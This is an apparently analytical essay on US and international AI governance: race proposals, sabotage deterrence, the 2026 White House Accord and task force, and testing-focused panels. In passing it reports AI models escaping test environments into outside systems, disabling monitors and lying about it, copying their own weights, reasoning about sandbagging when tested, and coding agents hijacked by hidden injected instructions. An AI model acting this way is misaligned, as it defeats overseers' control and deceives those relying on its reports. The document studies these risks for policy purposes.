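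The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines whose orders American suppliers must fill first. It suggested no budget, deadline or safety conditions.

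Its definition of AGI has two parts that don't match. The first requires AGI to be as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains. The second requires it to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. An AI that only equalled people would meet the first part but not the second, so Congress would have had trouble telling when it had won the race.

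The evidence in the commission's summary is about competition in technology generally. The commission says the United States leads in most of the ingredients of AI, such as computing power, models and data, but warns that China was advancing rapidly and had found some ways around export controls. In critical technologies overall, it called the two countries "neck and neck", as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. (The headline is misleading, because the commission only advises Congress.) This is decent evidence for spending more on AI, but it doesn't show that China had an AGI programme to race against, or that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. The case for a crash programme depends on at least the second claim.

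The political mood favoured this view. Axios (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the administration planned much regulation of AI. Yet the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 didn't mention AGI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the omission, arguing that the term has no clear definition and is irrelevant to the main questions of national policy.

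USCC changed its emphasis too. None of the ten key recommendations in its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) asks for an AGI programme, though one of them, on competition in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the idea survived in some form. In public, the commission concentrated on controlling chips. It wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in export-controlled chips. It also wanted to replace sales of the most powerful exportable chips with rental, so that customers in countries such as China could use them only through the cloud. Cloud providers would have to identify these customers and report suspicious activity. One advantage of renting is that the provider can later cut off a customer's access.

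USCC moved its crash-programme language to quantum computing, proposing a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. This recommendation is more specific than the one on AGI, since it names cryptography, drug discovery and materials science as the fields in which the United States should achieve an advantage. The commission acknowledged that it was presuming, rather than reporting, that China was racing to build quantum computers that could break codes.

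By March 2026, a USCC working group doubted that controlling chips would be enough. Its paper, *Two Loops* (2026), describes how openly available models reduce the computing power needed to use AI. Chinese manufacturers that use these models collect industrial data, which can give them an advantage even if American controls on training chips succeed. The United States might therefore reach AGI first and still, at least for a while, be worse at using AI in factories.

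### Trust as a condition of competing

The Atlantic Council commission, which published its findings in June 2026, also thinks a strategy focused only on building frontier models is not enough. Its findings cover six domains: innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy, and allies and partners. The commission wants the government to manage them together because weakness in one limits progress in the others, as when there isn't enough electricity to run the best models.

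The commission's distinctive claim is that the United States can't compete effectively unless Americans trust AI. Frederick Kempe, who served on it and runs the Atlantic Council, cites polling in which 60% of Americans distrust AI somewhat or fully. He also describes graduating students booing speakers who mentioned AI, and thousands of people protesting in Salt Lake City against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Distrust could slow a country down, since local opposition like that in Utah can delay or stop construction, and workers and patients can refuse to use AI tools. The commission believes that China, where the public is more optimistic, has fewer of these problems.

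The commission proposes to reduce distrust by giving people clear safeguards and visible benefits, such as better government services and treatments for chronic illness. The benefits might win over people who think AI does nothing for them, but are unlikely to reassure anyone who fears uncontrolled warfare, which the commission lists among the reasons for distrust. Those people would want evidence that developers can control their systems, and a government rushing to stay ahead may not wait for it.

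The commission's main practical proposal is a national AI scorecard that would continuously track indicators in all six domains, so officials could see which policies were working and correct the others. But the scorecard is meant to measure competitiveness. Unless its governance indicators included tests of whether people can control the models, the country's scores could improve while the danger grew.

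### Sabotage and haste

Hendrycks and colleagues cite USCC's proposed Manhattan Project as an example of a "monopoly strategy", which they think would make the United States less safe. One of the colleagues, Schmidt, had chaired NSCAI four years earlier.

If Chinese leaders learned of an American project that might produce superintelligence, they would have a reason to stop it. The United States could dominate China if the project succeeded, and China would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of the AI. China could stop the project without starting a war. Spies could tamper with the training data or with the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and hackers could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would be a late resort. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that protecting data centres by putting them deep underground could take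 three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

Hendrycks and colleagues criticise a somewhat different project from the one USCC proposed. They imagine a government compound in the desert that satellites could easily spot, while USCC wanted contracts with existing companies. A single strike would do less damage to data centres scattered around the country, but companies may be easier to spy on. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most of them.

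Hendrycks and colleagues write that large corporations were already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects" in 2025. If the prospect of superintelligence is enough to provoke sabotage, those projects are already targets, whether or not Congress declares a national programme. Declaring one would add an official intention to win, making it harder for China to assume the work was merely commercial.

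A race could also push each side to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat. If three competing projects each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

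### What the rival would do

Supporters of a lead reply that if one country holds back, another will take the lead. A rough calculation shows how much this reply depends on the rival's behaviour. Let p be the chance that whoever builds advanced AI loses control of it, and count that disaster as a loss of 1. Let D be the smaller loss to the United States if China builds it first and keeps control, and let r be the chance that China goes ahead if the United States holds back. The expected loss from racing is then p, and the expected loss from holding back is r × (p + (1 − p)D).

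If China is certain to go ahead, r is 1 and racing is better however large p is, because holding back would leave the world facing the same risk and put the United States second. If r is lower, the choice depends heavily on p. With invented values of 10% for both p and D, racing is better only if China is more than about 53% likely to go ahead. If p is 1% instead, racing is better once that likelihood exceeds about 9%. These figures are biased toward racing because they assume that the United States would win, that haste wouldn't make accidents more likely, and that nobody would sabotage anything.

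Hendrycks and colleagues would probably put r high for a voluntary pause. Armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They therefore accept much of the reply. They propose instead using the threat of sabotage to discourage any bid for monopoly and to get rivals to accept inspections, while keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. Inspections would lower r, because each side could hold back without trusting the other.

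They also want the United States to make more chips at home and admit more foreign AI scientists, as NSCAI did. So they accept a national lead but oppose using it to seek a monopoly. A rival would struggle to tell from outside whether the country was seeking one, because the same data centre can serve ordinary customers one week and train a far more dangerous model the next. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine the code on site and report only whether the operator was following the rules, though they describe this idea as speculative.

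### How much time the advice assumes

Most of NSCAI's plan assumes gradual progress. In the draft, the commissioners called the AI revolution "not a strategic surprise", because people could see how research would turn into applications before facing the full consequences for security. A chip factory or a digital academy takes years to produce anything, so one that Congress had only just funded before a sudden jump would come too late. One already running would still be valuable, especially a chip factory, since the supply of chips limits how many AI agents a country can run. NSCAI's proposed commitment on nuclear weapons doesn't depend on the pace of progress. It is easy to make, and it would matter most in a sudden transition, when commanders might be tempted to let machines decide because people were too slow.

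USCC's AGI programme makes most sense if AGI brings an abrupt and lasting advantage, because otherwise developing it second would be nearly as good as developing it first. But multi-year contracts are useful only if there are several years to carry them out. The commission also didn't explain how the government would control AGI once it had it, which would be the urgent question if AGI arrived suddenly. The 2025 rental scheme is better suited to an emergency because providers could end access at once, though its performance threshold is less suited because the Commerce Department would adjust it only periodically.

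The Atlantic Council commission wants a national strategy "explicitly designed for adaptation". Such a strategy works as long as officials can adapt as fast as AI changes. A continuously updated scorecard might show them an acceleration early, but it would give no warning of a sudden jump. A government that hadn't yet earned the public's trust also couldn't earn it in a few weeks.

Deterrence by sabotage also needs time, because a rival has to discover a project and disrupt it before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold speed-up from AI doing its own research would fit a decade of development into a year. A year might be long enough for sabotage, but it would leave very little time to negotiate inspections. If the change took only weeks, spies might report it too late. Leaders who expected so little warning would have a reason to attack early, before they could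 be sure the project was dangerous.

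## The view that companies should police themselves while government coordinates

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration divided responsibility for the risks of advanced AI between companies and the federal government. Companies would design their own safeguards and hire outsiders to check them, while officials would collect warnings, coordinate federal agencies and prosecute wrongdoing under existing law. The arrangement consists of a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump and the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days later.

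### The White House Accord

The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives who signed it on September 29: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also recently disclosed that models got beyond their test environments.

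Under the Accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
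- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that hears from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The commitments are not legally binding, but Trump called them "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn them into law.

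The outside auditor is probably the most valuable of the four, because frontier companies have so far done much of their own safety testing. But each company still decides what its controls are supposed to achieve. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes wording under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", which means as the company intended. If a company designs a monitor to review one in twenty of an AI agent's actions, and the monitor reliably does so, it is operating as intended even if the agent does something dangerous in the other nineteen. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

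The companies had no public deadlines until December 3, when officials met their representatives. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates from a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

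So the auditors should be in place a month before the minimum standards are, though a company that misses either date breaks no law. This order could work well if the auditors help to write demanding standards, but an auditor who helps to write a standard is less independent when judging it.

### What the task force is doing

According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Clayton leads the force with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The four adopted a charter at their first official meeting on October 15. If the 120 days run from then, their report is due on February 12, 2027.

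The charter gives the task force a fairly narrow job. It calls for plans to respond to AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. (Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that bind them to their own advantage.) The task force will also recommend ways for the government to respond better "under existing authorities". It will look at threats to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water. Its report must cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation might do.

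At the October meeting the leaders divided up the work, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads a committee on incident reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on carrying out the Accord. The White House account of the meeting mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

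Michael's committee has the most concrete task, which is to develop ways for AI laboratories to warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", in the White House's words, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. (A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) The task force had already dealt with one such incident, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. In a message to all AI companies, quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

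A reporting system of this kind would help if AI changed suddenly, because a laboratory's staff would know before anyone else. But every item the White House named is a problem of some kind, and a company whose new model could suddenly do a month of skilled work might have no breach, hack or jailbreak to report. The Accord has companies monitor their models' capabilities, but they report the results to their own boards. Unless "other issues" turns out to include unexpected jumps in ability, the government could first learn of one from a product launch.

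The task force also commissioned a report on AI's risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside advisers with no regulatory power. The report will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI czar, will lead the study. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, the study will draw on experts including Nobel laureates.

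Two signers of the Accord, Zuckerberg and Huang, are on that council. They were among the first 13 members Trump named, along with Google co-founder Sergey Brin, according to Particle.news' *Trump Names 13 Tech Leaders to PCAST to Advise on AI*. They understand the technology, but a study of "model control and accountability" is partly a study of their own companies. A charter that warns against regulatory capture ought to keep them from working on that chapter.

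### The case for the arrangement

The administration mainly argues that a laboratory should answer for what its model does, because it builds the model, knows it best and profits from it. Clayton says a company cannot blame an autonomous agent for acting on its own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites, in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who considers the AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist, also wants the laboratories to accept responsibility and come up with solutions.

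Clayton thinks the law already provides ways to deal with harm from AI. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he cites consumer-protection law, product-liability law and the Justice Department. He and Kupor oppose slowing development because they expect rival countries to continue.

The other argument is that rules work better when government and industry develop them together. Officials who wrote detailed rules alone might require the wrong tests, and companies that feared punishment might hide problems. Clayton, who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, expects ways of governing AI to emerge from dialogue. Hindustan Times reports that he points to the risk-management models that the SEC and the Federal Reserve use. He wants discussions candid enough to keep the government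 informed at each step without holding developers back. He may go further and let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

Another advantage of the arrangement is its speed. If the companies keep to their dates, all four layers will exist about four months after the signing, whereas the intelligence reforms after the September 11 attacks took more than two years to become law. The companies could also revise a voluntary standard in weeks if a new model made it obsolete.

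The comparison with finance, however, supports a tougher system than Clayton's. American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory organisation, but nearly all firms that deal with the public must join. The organisation can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. The Federal Reserve can examine a bank's books without its consent. Clayton also often compares AI with aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. Yet an airliner can't carry passengers until a federal agency has certified its design. In both industries, companies have their candid dialogue with officials who have the authority to refuse them.

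Existing liability law also works when a court can trace the damage to a company, put a price on it and make the company pay. A court could do this for twenty stray visa applications. But a cyberattack on a national power grid could cost far more than the developer is worth, and the threat of a lawsuit would then give the developer too little reason to be careful. Another gap is that some companies never signed the Accord, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers of open-weight models.

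### Who would check the companies

Critics in Congress say the government has promised oversight without giving anyone the means to carry it out. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just publicity. The White House has released few details about the task force and has not disclosed a budget. The charter refers to existing authorities, so the task force's leaders apparently have only the powers of their other jobs.

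The administration says the government would still check the work of companies that police themselves. Clayton said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and the task force is considering making incident reporting mandatory. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor says officials won't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work." Kupor suggests that independent auditors could report to company boards, while the government could still verify compliance and take enforcement action.

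This concedes a good deal to the critics. If officials adopted Kupor's plan and made reporting compulsory, the arrangement would resemble the system in finance much more than the Accord does. But the government would need the skill and staff to verify what an auditor says about a frontier model, and the obvious office for this work is in poor shape.

That office is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. President Biden's administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British budget at about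 £66 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government said in October it would invest another £120 million in its institute.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has run the centre since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

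Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and funding, which is possible, since it had little influence where it was. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House didn't answer the specific questions but said that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks.

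That reply doesn't address the problem, because neither the task force nor the science council tests models. The government's statements are also harder to judge now that the centre has stopped publishing its work. On December 3, for example, officials repeated their view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but outsiders would have more reason to believe it if they could see the centre's work.

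The centre still tests frontier models, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the best in Washington, but no one has to act on its findings. By July 2026 the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between people with access to the president.

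The episode complicates the objection that the government can't enforce anything. Although the Accord has no enforcement mechanism, the executive branch can evidently block a model when it wants to. But outsiders can't tell what would lead it to do so. Because there is no rule, companies can't prepare, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. Publishing the centre's test results, along with the results that would trigger a block, would fix much of this without a new regulator.

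### A commission instead

Among proposals for new panels, the main rival to this arrangement is Zoë Baird's bipartisan congressional commission, with its six-month deadline for an initial report. Baird gives it four questions:

- What is the federal government's role, which capabilities does it have or urgently need, how fast can it build them, and what emergency action could it take in the meantime?
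- What are the responsibilities of the companies that develop AI and of those that deploy it, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, government agencies and allied countries share information, so that regulators see risks before they become harms?
- Which international alliances are most urgent, and what agreements should the United States reach with China?

Michael's committee is already working on part of the information-sharing question, and the task force must also say how government could respond better. But Clayton's group is looking for improvements within existing powers and has instructions to prevent overregulation, while Baird's commission would ask which powers should exist. The commission could still decide that voluntary audits are enough, and that conclusion would be more credible from a group that had been free to reject it.

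Baird's precedents suggest that such commissions can recognize a threat early, but that the government may still be unprepared for it. When the Cold War ended, some members of Congress argued that the CIA had lost its purpose. A commission recommended that the intelligence agencies turn to newer threats such as terrorism, years before most Americans took terrorism seriously. Yet after September 11, 2001, the agencies still needed a plan for sharing information with one another.

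The private task force of 2002 was more successful. The Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened it, and agencies began to follow its plan before Congress made it law. But those agencies were acting after a disaster, while Baird is asking for the same urgency because of warnings, mostly from the companies' own leaders.

The politics have shifted since Baird made the proposal on October 23. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control them, with the power to subpoena witnesses, when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Baird hoped the work would start early enough for that Congress to be ready by spring. If a commission began on January 3, it would make its initial report in early July, almost five months after Clayton's is due. By then it would at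 least know whether the companies had met their January deadlines.

Trump might veto a law to create the commission or to act on its advice. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who favours much stronger rules, doubts that strict limits on AI could win that many votes, but sees signs that mandatory incident reporting might.

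Wiblin also suggests putting proper funding for CAISSI into a bill that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI through a defence act and could create Baird's commission the same way. Hearings need no presidential signature and could start in January. Committees could ask the companies under oath which models they are training and what their unpublished safety tests found.

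## The view that governments must first be able to see and measure

Some panels think AI policy should start with governments' ability to measure AI systems. In their view, before governments choose whether to race, restrict AI or trust companies, they need to know what models can do, how often models cause harm and whether safeguards work. Companies now know much more about all of this than governments do. Getting access to company data isn't enough, because a congressional committee that obtains a company's unpublished safety tests still has to judge whether the tests are any good.

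The *International AI Safety Report*, the UN's scientific panel, and a working group that advised California's governor have each developed this view in detail. The three are not fully independent. Bengio, who leads or co-leads the two international efforts, reviewed a draft of the California report. Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's lead writers, helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

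### The evidence dilemma

AI models improve within months, while evidence about their effects takes longer to collect. Bengio and colleagues trace the evidence dilemma to this mismatch. They warn that a government acting early may adopt a rule that doesn't work or even does harm, and then find it hard to remove, but that if it waits for conclusive data, people may suffer harm that a rule would have prevented. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report that if governments wait and AI's capabilities leap suddenly, it might be too late to limit the damage.

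A simple model shows when waiting is worse than acting. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 if a certain danger is real, which has a probability of 10%. A year of research would settle whether it is. Acting now costs 1 in either case. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is imaginary. If the danger is real, there is a probability q that the harm arrives during the year and the government loses 100. Otherwise, the government adopts the rule in time, at a cost of 1. The expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (100q + (1 − q)). This is about 0.3 if q is 2%, so waiting is better, and about 2.1 if q is 20%, so acting is better. The two options have equal expected costs when q is about 9%.

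These numbers are invented to show what the choice depends on. The more likely a sudden change is, the higher q is, and the stronger the case for acting early. The case for waiting also assumes that the research will give an answer. If tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, the government runs the risk for a year and learns very little.

### Where experts disagree about losing control

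The *International AI Safety Report* is an attempt to collect the existing evidence. More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil-society groups commented on a full version. The writers decided which comments to accept, so no government or company had a veto. The edition's list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. The second edition covers less ground than the 2025 edition, because Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.

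The contributors disagree a good deal. Kapoor was one of the writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser, but so were Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who worry far more about people losing control of AI. The chapter on losing control is therefore a useful guide to the dispute.

Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to evade monitoring, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop them. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, either because someone told them to or because training gave them goals nobody intended. Finally, people would have to deploy them where they could do serious damage.

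Training can produce an unintended goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the coin's usual spot.

The evidence on abilities was mixed in late 2025, when Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting it. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave a false account of it. In another laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. But models still lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities that loss of control would require.

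Some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think it will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the 2025 edition's experts also disagreed about the timing of a group of risks that included loss of control, large-scale hacking and biological attacks. Some thought these were decades away, while others thought they could harm whole societies within months.

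More laboratory studies probably won't end this disagreement, because when researchers set up a situation likely to elicit misbehavior from a model, one side sees an early warning and the other sees an artificial experiment. Deployment would be easier to study. Officials could find out fairly quickly which grid operators, banks and cloud providers let AI agents act without approval, and what permissions those agents have. That information would be useful whichever side is right about the models.

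The 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems are harder to dismiss as artificial, because they affected real outsiders. By July, the United Nations panel had written that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that cases of agents violating them were accumulating.

### Why testing fails

The UN panel's 40 members come from every region of the world, including two each from the United States and China. Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The panel does not cover military uses of AI, including for chemical and biological misuse. It can therefore tell governments how criminals use AI to attack computers, but not how armies might use the same abilities. The exclusion leaves out some of the settings where losing control of AI would be most dangerous.

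The United Nations panel gives six reasons why tests are a poor guide to what a model can do and how safe it is:

- Companies know far more about their models than anyone else. They design most of the safety tests themselves and choose most of the results that governments see.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, so it may do much worse on new questions.
- Many tests have become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, which leaves little room to tell a very capable model from a better one.
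- Models can deceive people about their knowledge, plans or abilities.
- Models can sometimes recognise that they are taking a test, and may then conceal a dangerous ability.
- Agents use tools and work for long periods without supervision, and groups of agents may fail in ways that no single agent would.

Governments could solve some of these problems by paying for harder tests, keeping the questions secret and requiring companies to give inspectors access. Deception and test recognition are more troubling because they may get worse as models improve. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model generated during an honesty test. The text includes a suspicion that the model is being tested and discusses doing badly on purpose.

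Tests can also mislead when a model hides nothing. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

A failed safety test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If a model helps a tester design a weapon, it clearly has that ability. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, the tester may have asked the wrong way, or the model may have held back. Governments can reasonably use tests as grounds for caution, but they should be much slower to treat a pass as proof of safety.

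The UN panel still considers the evidence dilemma "not insurmountable" and describes three ways to improve the evidence. Testers can have agents do realistic jobs in simulated workplaces, which costs more than a question-and-answer test. Researchers can study a model's written reasoning and internal activity for signs of dishonesty, though independent evaluators need deeper access to do this with closed models. Companies and governments can keep monitoring a model after its release, through incident reports and anonymised usage data.

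### Agents and unmeasured rules

The United Nations panel calls agents a "governance step change" because they act on the world directly. A chatbot's user can ignore a bad answer, but an agent may already have run the code, sent the payment or instructed other agents before anyone looks. Outsiders can also hijack agents. In one set of experiments, attackers hid instructions in the documents and code that programming agents read, and the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

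The panel found that having a person review every step an agent takes doesn't automatically improve results. It thinks people should concentrate on decisions that are uncertain, depend heavily on context or raise ethical questions. It also observes that nobody has yet made "human oversight" measurable. A useful standard might specify how quickly a person must be able to stop an agent and which of its actions they must be able to reverse. Inspectors would also have to test the whole system, including its tools and surroundings, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a bank account.

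The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws and technical standards to companies' voluntary commitments. Most operate at the company level, and few include a way to measure whether they improve safety. Some have no means of measurement, and others measure only inputs, such as the number of employees a company trains.

This finding is a problem both for supporters of company self-policing, who can't show that audits prevent accidents, and for supporters of regulation, who can't show that their laws do. It is also a problem for the panel, which writes elsewhere that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. If hardly anyone has measured what these instruments do, it's hard to know whether they are the necessary ones.

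The panel doesn't rank the 40 types, and it doesn't recommend licensing frontier models, slowing their development or stopping a release after a particular test result. Bengio and colleagues similarly describe how hard it is to decide when the risk of losing control would justify mandatory safeguards, and leave that decision to governments. The UN panel comes closest to a recommendation when it calls a UN-based forum for developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

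The UN's political leadership is free to go further. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) quoted Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urging leaders to act without delay, but he didn't say what action to take. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will inform talks between governments in New York in May 2027.

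### The history behind California's proposals

California's working group was able to be more specific. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train, and asked three academic leaders what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published its final report in June 2025, after receiving more than 60 responses to a draft. The report took no position on any particular bill, but a law that Newsom signed that September adopted several of its ideas.

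Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They count simulations and history as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Much of their argument rests on three historical cases.

The internet's early designers built it for a small group of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines connected to it. The program copied itself uncontrollably and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had known about such weaknesses for years, but the weaknesses were very hard to remove by the time the internet became a commercial network. The group concludes that governments should consider safety while a technology's basic design can still change.

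In the tobacco case, companies concealed what they knew. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed the link while they emphasised doubt in public. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. The companies settled with state governments in 1998 and paid an estimated $200 billion or more over the next 25 years.

Energy companies also understood climate change better than they admitted. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later projected warming fairly accurately, but the company publicly treated these projections as speculation. The group thinks independent assessment could have given governments this information much earlier.

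Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies have been more open about danger than tobacco companies were, and the group says it doesn't assume the same motives. A bigger problem is that all three warnings proved correct. A fairer sample would include technologies that alarmed people but turned out to be fairly safe, so that acting early would have been a mistake. The cases are good evidence that a company can know about a danger long before the public does, but weak evidence of how often early warnings are right.

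The group also briefly cites pesticide controls, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked. Seat belts save thousands of lives a year and don't stop people from driving where they want.

### What California's working group proposed

The first proposal is transparency. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know more about how developers obtain training data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release, and about how people use the models. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. The group expects disclosure to cost fairly little because companies already produce much of this information for themselves. It wants details of a specific vulnerability to go first, in private, to those who can fix it.

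The group also wants evaluation by third parties with no commercial ties to the developer, because companies may not know everything about their own models or may not disclose what they know. This would exclude the auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord. Thousands of outside researchers are willing to look for flaws, but companies' terms of service often forbid it, and researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. The group favours a "safe harbour" for good-faith safety research, like the protection that security researchers have. It also wants a system for sharing findings with other developers, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's.

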